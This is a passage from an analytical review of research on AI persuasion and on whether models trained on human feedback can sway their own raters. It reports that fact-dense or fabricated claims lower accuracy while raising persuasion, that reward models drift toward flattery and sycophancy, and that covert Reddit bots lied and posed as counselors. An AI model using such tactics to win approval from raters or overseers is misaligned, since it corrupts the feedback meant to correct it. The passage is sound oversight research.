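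| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. They found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

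It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size. This gap is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They could not see what OpenAI had changed in those seven months, but the company was presumably trying to make a better assistant, not a more persuasive one. If so, ordinary training can make a model considerably more persuasive as a side effect.

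*Levers* found conversation more persuasive than a single message. This conflicts with a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), in which interactive messages did not clearly outperform a generic one. The *Levers* result is more precise, but it doesn't show that the exchange itself persuades people, because a seven-turn conversation contains much more text than a single 200-word message.

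### Selecting replies by their effect on people

One part of the *Levers* study comes close to the situation that worries people about evaluators, because it optimized a system directly on human reactions. The researchers started with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, and a record of how each person's opinion had changed. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would be. At each turn of new conversations, the reward model then selected the message to send from 12 drafts, or from 20 in the last experiment.

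With this selection, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase is in line with the 51 percent that the researchers give as the largest gain from post-training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

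Commercial models gained much less from selection, and in the first of two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the drafts differ too little for selection to help.

Selection is a weak form of optimization because it can only choose among replies that the model would have written anyway. Suppose that one reply in a hundred is of an unusually persuasive kind. Even a perfect reward model could send such a reply only when one of the 12 drafts happened to be of that kind, and the chance of that is

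1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent.

The earlier illustration of RLHF also started from one answer in a hundred, and training raised the share of such answers to about 80 percent. The persuading model in the *Levers* study also did not learn from one conversation to the next. Its gains are therefore a poor guide to the most that training on human reactions could achieve. The researchers give another reason to expect larger gains. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions, so the reward model could not choose between strategies.

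### Instructions and personal information

Each model in the *Levers* study received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect by 27 percent, from 8.3 points with the simplest instructions to 10.6.

Two psychological strategies did worse than the simplest instruction. One was moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, as the canvassers in Miami did. Deep canvassing may still work when people use it, since Hackenburg and colleagues point out that listeners may find an AI less empathetic than a human canvasser.

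Personalizing messages made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried putting each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the instructions, training models on personal details such as age and party, and giving those details to the reward model. No method added more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.4 points. Most experiments can't detect a gain that small, which may explain why *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to individual readers.

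But even without personal information, a chatbot responds to what the person writes. The small gain shows that knowing about people in advance adds little to that, at least on political questions. It doesn't show that responding to a person's objections is useless.

### Information density

The instruction to use facts probably worked because it increased the models' *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

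Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. With so few sets, the correlation is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99. In a broader analysis of all the combinations in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasiveness, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

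This does not account well for what the reward model did. On open models, selecting replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would be worth about

1.15 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 points,

but persuasiveness rose by 2.3 points. The rate of 0.3 comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to selection, but the gap is large. The reward model probably also favored better claims, better wording or better timing, and the published figures don't show which. An optimizer can find what works on people without anyone being able to name it.

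To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve by combining all the methods, the researchers trained a program to predict the effect of each combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. They then picked the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations had moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among participants in those 500 conversations who had initially disagreed, the average was 26.1 points.

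These conversations averaged 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At the same rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in their 2026 comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers by limiting how much the AI could write. The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to keep them short. Because the models followed length instructions only loosely, the researchers reset the target every day to bring the AI's average close to the debaters'.

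When the AI was slowed, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (plausible range −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. Conversations lasted as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the lost lead.

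Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims they made explained 89 percent of the variation in how far they moved people. On this scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion, so the tenth claim adds more than the thirtieth.

The number of claims doesn't seem to be all that matters. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they then made between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims better or explained them more fully.

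The experiment also changed the length and speed of replies together, so it can't show which mattered more. It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might move them a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying for evaluators, because a system could then win approval by padding its answers with claims that nobody examines.

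### The cost in accuracy

In the *Levers* study, software checked 466,769 claims against the web and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually lowered the share of their claims that were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Using the reward model to select responses lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

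In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conversations. Since these conversations also contained four times as many claims, a participant would have seen about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

False claims were not clearly more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one large model to make up evidence, it persuaded people no better than it did with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction to make up evidence raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests another reason for the falling accuracy. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material.

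This could also explain why false claims seemed to matter more in the conspiracy experiments, where instructing the chatbot to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half. Most political positions have some true facts in their favor, but a false conspiracy theory has fewer, so a chatbot that can't invent evidence soon has little to offer.

More persuasive AI models are not always less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 study, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

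Participants in the 2026 study hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Their feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. If a developer trained a model on these people's ratings of how informative each answer was, the training would reward adding a false claim as much as adding a true one.

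### Arguing back less

People may also treat an AI differently from a human opponent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. It argued against whatever the participant had said at the start.

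Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI either had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to change its mind. Making fewer arguments for their own side left them more open to the other.

In the study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the effect was instead larger when participants thought the chatbot was human. The topic may explain the difference. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise has little reason to suspect a conversation partner's motives, whereas people who distrust the authorities may care a great deal about who is speaking. Rating an AI's answer about a recipe or a spreadsheet is probably more like the conversation about exercise. A rater who never argues back also misses a chance to discover that an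 answer is weak.

### Extrapolating to stronger models

The 15.9-point average is the best result from the combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, and the newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so other combinations or newer models could exceed it. The AI systems in the 2026 study moved people by about 13 points, more than the 10.6 that the *Levers* study found with similar instructions. But participants in the 2026 study discussed only ten positions, which debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well, so the difference doesn't measure how much models improved.

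Larger models will probably be only a few points more persuasive if nothing else changes. This forecast is of limited use because developers rarely change only a model's size. The jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o shows that new training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, and nobody can predict the effect of future training methods from how persuasiveness rises with size.

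Adding more claims should bring smaller and smaller gains. With 37 claims per conversation, the AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than with 12. If every doubling adds the same amount, each is worth

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

An AI that made 74 claims would then gain another 2.6 points, but at the same number of words per claim, the person would have to read nearly 4,000 words, more than many people would finish or absorb. A much stronger system would need to persuade in another way, such as by predicting which few claims will matter to a particular person. The small gains from personal information suggest that the models of 2025 could not do this well, but they don't show that it is impossible.

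What makes an AI persuasive also depends on the goal, as the petition experiments showed. A system optimized for ratings would learn whatever raises ratings, and we can't predict from the political experiments what that would be or how well it would work.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside experiments may be attention, because few people will choose to sit through a long, dense political conversation with a chatbot. This would give elections some protection, but it would protect feedback from paid raters less, because reading the answers is their job.

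## Do results from survey volunteers carry over to people who evaluate AI output?

A chatbot that argued covertly against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed them, while a single open conversation changed other users' views about ten times as much. This is the best evidence yet that persuasion experiments overstate how much AI persuades people in everyday life. It is less reassuring about evaluators, because they have to read what the AI writes.

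### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants agree to discuss a subject the researchers picked, and the AI argues its case from the first message. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people who used a chatbot over a long period and raised subjects themselves.

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

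Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

The open conversation moved people from the same pool by a large amount, so stubbornness can't explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect. Small effects could have built up over the eight weeks of repeated exposure, but the total effect was close to zero.

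But the covert chatbot argued only when the topic arose, so many users may have seen few of its arguments. Suppose that the topic came up for one user in ten, and that each of those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation. The average shift across the whole group would then be

0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 standard deviations,

which is almost exactly what Kalla measured. The average could also be this low if everyone saw the arguments and hardly anyone found them convincing. An evaluator should worry about the first possibility and take comfort from the second, and the average alone can't distinguish them. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

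### Is attention the bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person first has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because researchers pay people to receive the message.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that this will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Simon cites Chen and colleagues, who estimate that a campaign would spend between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is useful but modest, considering how little an extra conversation with a chatbot costs.

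Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

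These figures are weak evidence about AI persuasion. An advertisement made with AI can't answer objections, so we can learn little from its failure about conversations with AI. Elections have no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. A polling error of four points has many possible causes and could easily hide an effect of one point. Anyone the advertisements persuaded early would already have appeared in the polls as a Republican voter.

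Tadepalli's evidence about text messages is more relevant, because it measures attention directly. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. These figures come from a single campaign. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these chatbots record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. They can also hold thousands of conversations a day, so a low reply rate can still produce many conversations. At the same rate, a million texts would bring 17,000 replies.

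Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But a successful covert operation would be harder to catch, so the known cases may be the clumsy ones.

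The attention argument also has a counterexample, described in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to write comments for accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of real users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counselor. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

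Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. But the AI did persuade people on the forum, outside a laboratory, where it didn't have to win their attention because they had asked for arguments. The attention argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to persuade few people, but gives little reason to expect it to fail with those who are already reading.

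### Raters have to read

The attention limit hardly applies to paid raters because, like survey participants, they are paid to read. Some raters skim, especially if they earn more by working faster, but this gives them little protection from persuasion because they can then judge only an answer's surface features.

Raters usually read different material, though. The person who wrote the prompt chooses the subject, and the answer may be a recipe or a piece of code. Even when the subject is political, the rater's task is to judge the answer, not to say how they would vote. So the 0.36 standard deviations from Kalla's open conversation can't be used to estimate how far an answer moves its rater. The 0.034 can't either, because the covert chatbot may have had little effect mostly because its topic seldom came up, while the answer a rater judges is always on the topic that matters for its score.

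Raters also know they are there to judge, which might put them on guard. Several experiments have tested whether people resist an AI better when they expect it to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges, and the warning reduced the AI's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy positions, chosen mainly because chatbots had been very persuasive on them before, and found that disclosing the chatbot's aim also reduced persuasion. One version of the disclosure let people read the chatbot's exact instructions before the chat and kept a banner above and below the messages.

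In *Just the facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to their belief in conspiracy theories. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the estimate was imprecise. The warning weakened an effect of roughly 11 points by an estimated 1.8 points, but the plausible range ran from weakening it by 6.1 points to strengthening it by 2.5. The warning could therefore have cut the effect in half without the experiment detecting it.

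People warned about persuasion learn what the AI is trying to make them believe, but raters instructed to pick the better of two answers don't. A model that has learned to win approval may have no stated aim to disclose, so raters can't count on the same protection.

### Quizzes with money at stake

Political questions have no agreed right answer, and survey participants lose nothing by changing their minds. But much of what raters judge does have a right answer, and people might resist persuasion better when they are rewarded for finding it.

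Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with 1,242 people. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events. Some people took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as they took it.

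For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. The rules prohibited web searches.

The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

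| Quiz taker's partner | When the partner argued for the right answer | When the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Human persuader | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

Claude improved people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and reduced it about twice as much as they did when arguing for the wrong one. Neither the reward nor the notice about unhelpful advice prevented the drop, although most people still chose correctly.

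An adviser that is usually right would therefore leave people better off on average. If Claude had argued for the right answer nine times out of ten and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been

0.9 × 82.4 + 0.1 × 55.1 ≈ 79.7 percent,

well above the 70.2 percent they managed alone. This is good news for someone who wants help with a quiz. Evaluation has a different purpose, which is to catch the cases where the model is wrong, and in those cases people's accuracy fell from 70 to 55 percent. A better average can hide a worse record on exactly the answers that training needs to correct.

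A second experiment used questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts, and DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 17.5 points lower than that of people who worked alone. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the first experiment's human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones.

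Claude's messages were also about five times as long as the human persuaders' (70 words per question compared with 14), but length did not clearly explain its advantage. Of the features that Liu and colleagues tested together, only the use of words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for a significant part of it. They advise caution because they counted words without examining how Claude used them. If this finding holds, a persuader can sway someone's choice between two answers just by sounding confident.

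### Do people learn to discount a bad adviser?

The quizzes also give reason for optimism, because Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as people answered more questions. At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. The lead fell by about 1 point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people kept following it when it was right.

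Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before such an experience and 60.5 percent afterwards. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. Quiz takers seem to have noticed Claude's errors and trusted it less, as Mercier would expect people to do with an unreliable source.

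However, they could notice only because they already knew some of the answers. Half of Claude's advice was also wrong by design, so they had far more chances to catch errors than they would with a model that is usually accurate.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder questions. They wrote 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students who tried them alone got 47 percent right, no better than guessing. In the main experiments, participants answered all the puzzles and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI consistently argued for correct answers with some participants and for wrong answers with others.

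Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation quickly learned which AI to rely on. They relied on the helpful AI 67 percent of the time and on the unhelpful one 21 percent. Participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn this. The consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the consistently right one 38 percent, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

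The difficulty of the questions probably explains why these participants learned nothing without feedback while the quiz takers learned something. People who were right 70 percent of the time on their own had some basis for catching an adviser's mistakes, unlike people who were guessing. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two studies also differed in their participants and in how often the AI was wrong.

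For the optimistic argument, this means recovery may need a signal from outside the conversation, which raters often don't get. In a further experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Across the experiments, flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### Debate, and judges who hear both sides

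*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested what happens when a judge hears two persuaders argue against each other, rather than one persuader as in a quiz. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

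Human judges who followed debates chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without help. Debates also raised the accuracy of weaker language models serving as judges from 48 to 76 percent.

Khan and colleagues then optimized the debaters for persuasiveness, for instance by having them write several drafts and keeping the one a judge would probably find most convincing. A similar method made chatbots more persuasive but less accurate in the *Levers* experiments, whereas in the debates it made judges more accurate. Both sides got better at winning, but the side with the right answer improved more, presumably because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

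This is the most encouraging result for relying on human judgment, because it suggests that optimizing for persuasion needn't make the judge less accurate. But it depends on an unusual setup in which both debaters had read a text containing the answer and the judge could trust the quotations from it. Many disputed claims can't be settled by quoting a document everyone accepts as authoritative.

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the test to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single persuader with a randomly assigned side. They were also more accurate with debate than when working alone on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. That comparison gave mixed results on tasks where judges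 had the same information as the debaters. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. All the judges were language models, so the study supports Khan and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't show that it holds for people on the new tasks.

### Expertise, opposing arguments and time to check

People seem to be more easily persuaded of true answers than false ones when they know the subject. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI arguing for a true answer was more persuasive than one arguing for a false answer only when participants had been very confident at the start. Among people who were unsure, true and false arguments worked equally well. Confidence isn't the same as knowledge, but this result and the quiz takers who caught Claude's errors together suggest that evaluators are least likely to be misled on subjects they could have judged without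 help, while developers increasingly need judgments on subjects that few people could judge that way.

Opposing arguments help people who lack that knowledge. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that a second AI could undo the effect a misleading one had just had on people's beliefs, although the second AI had the advantage of being assigned to correct false claims. Debate doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which side is wrong. An ordinary comparison between two answers resembles debate but usually lacks opposing arguments, because both answers may come from the same model and neither points out the other's mistakes.

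The evidence about time is thinner. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A participant would have had

14 × 60 / 37 ≈ 23 seconds

for each claim, including the time it took to read the messages and write replies. Nobody can check many claims at that pace. Slowing the AI to human speed made it less persuasive but also cut the number of claims, so that test can't show whether extra time to think helped.

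Participants in the quizzes and in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were not allowed to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge and the adviser's word to go on. A rater who can search the web or run code should do better, if the pay covers the time it takes. Even then, a model trained on raters' approval may have learned which mistakes they don't check for, whereas the persuaders in these experiments had never learned from the participants' decisions.

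## Can an opinion change that soon fades still corrupt a feedback signal?

A short-lived opinion change can still corrupt a feedback signal because raters record their judgments when an answer's influence on them is strongest. Those judgments stay in the training data after the influence fades. If a rater changes their mind about a choice the next day, the reward model still learns from the original choice. Fading protects the signal only if raters judge the answers again after the influence has faded and developers use those second judgments.

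### How soon developers use a label

Developers can update an assistant several times before most of a shift in opinion fades. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Paid workers chatted with a model and, at every step, chose between two responses right after reading them. About once a week, the researchers used the new choices to update the reward model and the assistant, then gave the workers the new assistant. In the experiments on British policies, about 60 percent of the shift in opinion had faded after a month. At a weekly pace, the assistant would have gone through four updates by then.

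Some developers now update their models even faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users of the coding tool Cursor respond to its model's edits within an hour. The company can use those responses to produce a new version of the model in about five hours.

New labels don't necessarily displace old ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. The team trained each new reward model on all the labels it had collected so far. The September 2024 model correctly predicted 72.5 percent of raters' choices in that month's main batch, and the late December model predicted 74.2 percent of them. The team wanted this result, and kept its instructions to raters nearly constant so that old and new labels would agree. But if something had temporarily swayed the raters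 in September, the December model would have preserved the effect on their choices too.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73 percent, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. Training runs the formula in reverse, looking for scores that fit the choices raters made:

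score of A − score of B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B).

In an invented example, answer A is worse than answer B but more persuasively worded. If the wording had no effect, raters would choose A 40 percent of the time. Right after they read A, its wording raises that share by 12 percentage points. A month later, the effect has faded to 4.8 points, 40 percent of its original size.

| When raters choose | Share choosing A | Score gap (A − B) | Ranked first |
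|---|---|---|---|
| Without the push | 40% | −0.41 | B |
| Right after reading | 52% | +0.08 | A |
| A month later | 44.8% | −0.21 | B |

The raters recover enough to prefer B again, but the developer collected their labels on the day, so the reward model ranks A first.

The 12 points in this example measure choice probability, so they can't be equated with the 12 or 13 points on an attitude scale by which chatbots have moved political opinions. The example takes its 40 percent from opinions about policies, and a rater's liking for an answer may fade faster or more slowly.

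Optimization increases the effect of even a small lead like 0.08. Suppose the model initially writes A and B equally often, and training reweights them by e^(β × reward), the rule introduced earlier. With β at 3, labels from unpersuaded raters would reduce A's share to 23 percent, while the labels actually collected raise it to 56 percent. With β at 10, the shares would be 2 percent and 69 percent. Most of the harm comes from losing the penalty A deserved rather than from the small bonus it received.

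### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Raters also misread answers, disagree about taste and click the wrong button, but errors like these mostly cancel out. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of responses. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, including pairs where people disagreed. When tested on unanimous pairs, the first model predicted 70.9 percent of the choices and the second 71.0 percent, up from 66.8 percent before training. The raters were judging how engaging a response was, and the researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

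Simple arithmetic shows why random errors do so little harm. Suppose raters in the example click the wrong button one time in ten. The share of labels favoring A becomes

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 percent.

Random slips pull the share toward 50 percent but can't carry it past 50 unless raters slip more than half the time. A developer who knows the error rate can even correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for a method that trains a model directly on preference labels, and puts the usual error rate between 5 and 20 percent. In terms of shares, the same reasoning gives

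(0.42 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.40,

which recovers the true figure. At an error rate of 50 percent, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

This correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Persuasion pushes raters toward the more persuasive answer, so the correction can make the bias worse. In the example, it raises 52 percent to 52.5 percent, slightly widening A's lead. A single error rate may not fit ordinary mistakes either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

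When errors favor one answer, collecting more labels makes the wrong result more certain. If 100 unpersuaded raters compared A and B, A would win a majority about 2 percent of the time. With persuaded raters, A would win about 62 percent of the time if there were 100 of them and practically every time if there were 10,000.

Nie and colleagues at Meta found that users usually give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. Models that predicted thumbs-up ratings therefore came to favor flattery. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the models came to favor long answers over asking questions. Millions of users can share such habits, so a larger sample would have reproduced the resulting bias more precisely. The team stopped optimizing its chatbots directly for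 predicted thumbs-up ratings and used the predictions only as an extra score when selecting training examples.

A push can matter even if it affects only some raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if it changes the probability of a choice by δ in a fraction *f* of the labels, the overall probability changes by *f* × δ. In the example, A needs 10 more points to tie with B, so the 12-point push would have to affect more than five-sixths of the labels to reverse the ranking. If it affected only half of them, A would get 46 percent and the score gap would be −0.16. The reward model would still score A below B, but by less than half as much as it should.

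Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers. A correlation like this would not change the average shift in ratings, but it would make the shift harder for a developer to detect.

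### When training amplifies the lean

Shapira and colleagues prove when a lean in raters' choices becomes a change in a model's behavior. Their result about optimization applies to any behavior, not only to sycophancy. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that show the behavior. Reweighting answers by e^(β × reward) changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M.

Here M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers that show the behavior, M₀ is the average among those that don't, and M is the average over all answers. The behavior becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. With gentle optimization, the condition is that answers that show the behavior have a higher average reward than those that don't.

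In the example, where A and B start out equally common and β is 3, the formula gives the rise from 50 to 56 percent. If a model never writes answers like A, *p* is zero and optimization can't make them more common. When β is large, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate M₁, so a behavior can spread even if its average reward is lower. Optimization could therefore favor attempts to sway raters even if most of them fail, as long as a few work exceptionally well.

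The difference in reward comes from raters' choices between an answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues average, over such pairs, the log odds that raters choose the answer with the behavior. They prove that the reward model gives the behavior a higher average reward if this average is above zero and a lower one if it is below zero.

Raters can therefore lean toward a behavior in most comparisons without the reward model favoring it. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters choose the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 55 percent of the time. In the tenth pair, the agreement is blatant and only 5 percent choose it. The average is

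(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11,

so the reward model would penalize agreement on average. One firm rejection outweighs nine mild lapses. This is good news for the optimist, but the protection might not survive the next round of training. If the model learned to avoid blatant agreement, only the mild cases would be left, the average would rise to +0.20, and the reward model would start to favor agreement.

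The proof assumes unlimited labels and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If the fit is imperfect, the lean is certain to raise the behavior's average reward only when it exceeds a threshold.

These formulas don't include time. They depend on what raters chose when they labeled the answers, so an opinion change that lasts ten minutes affects training as much as one that lasts for life, if both are equally strong during labeling.

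If developers can recognize a behavior, they can subtract a penalty from its reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model agree with mistakes more often. But a model may endorse a mistake only by implication or through selective framing, and training could exploit the errors of any program meant to detect such endorsements. Undue persuasion would probably be at least as hard to recognize.

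### What later judgment can repair

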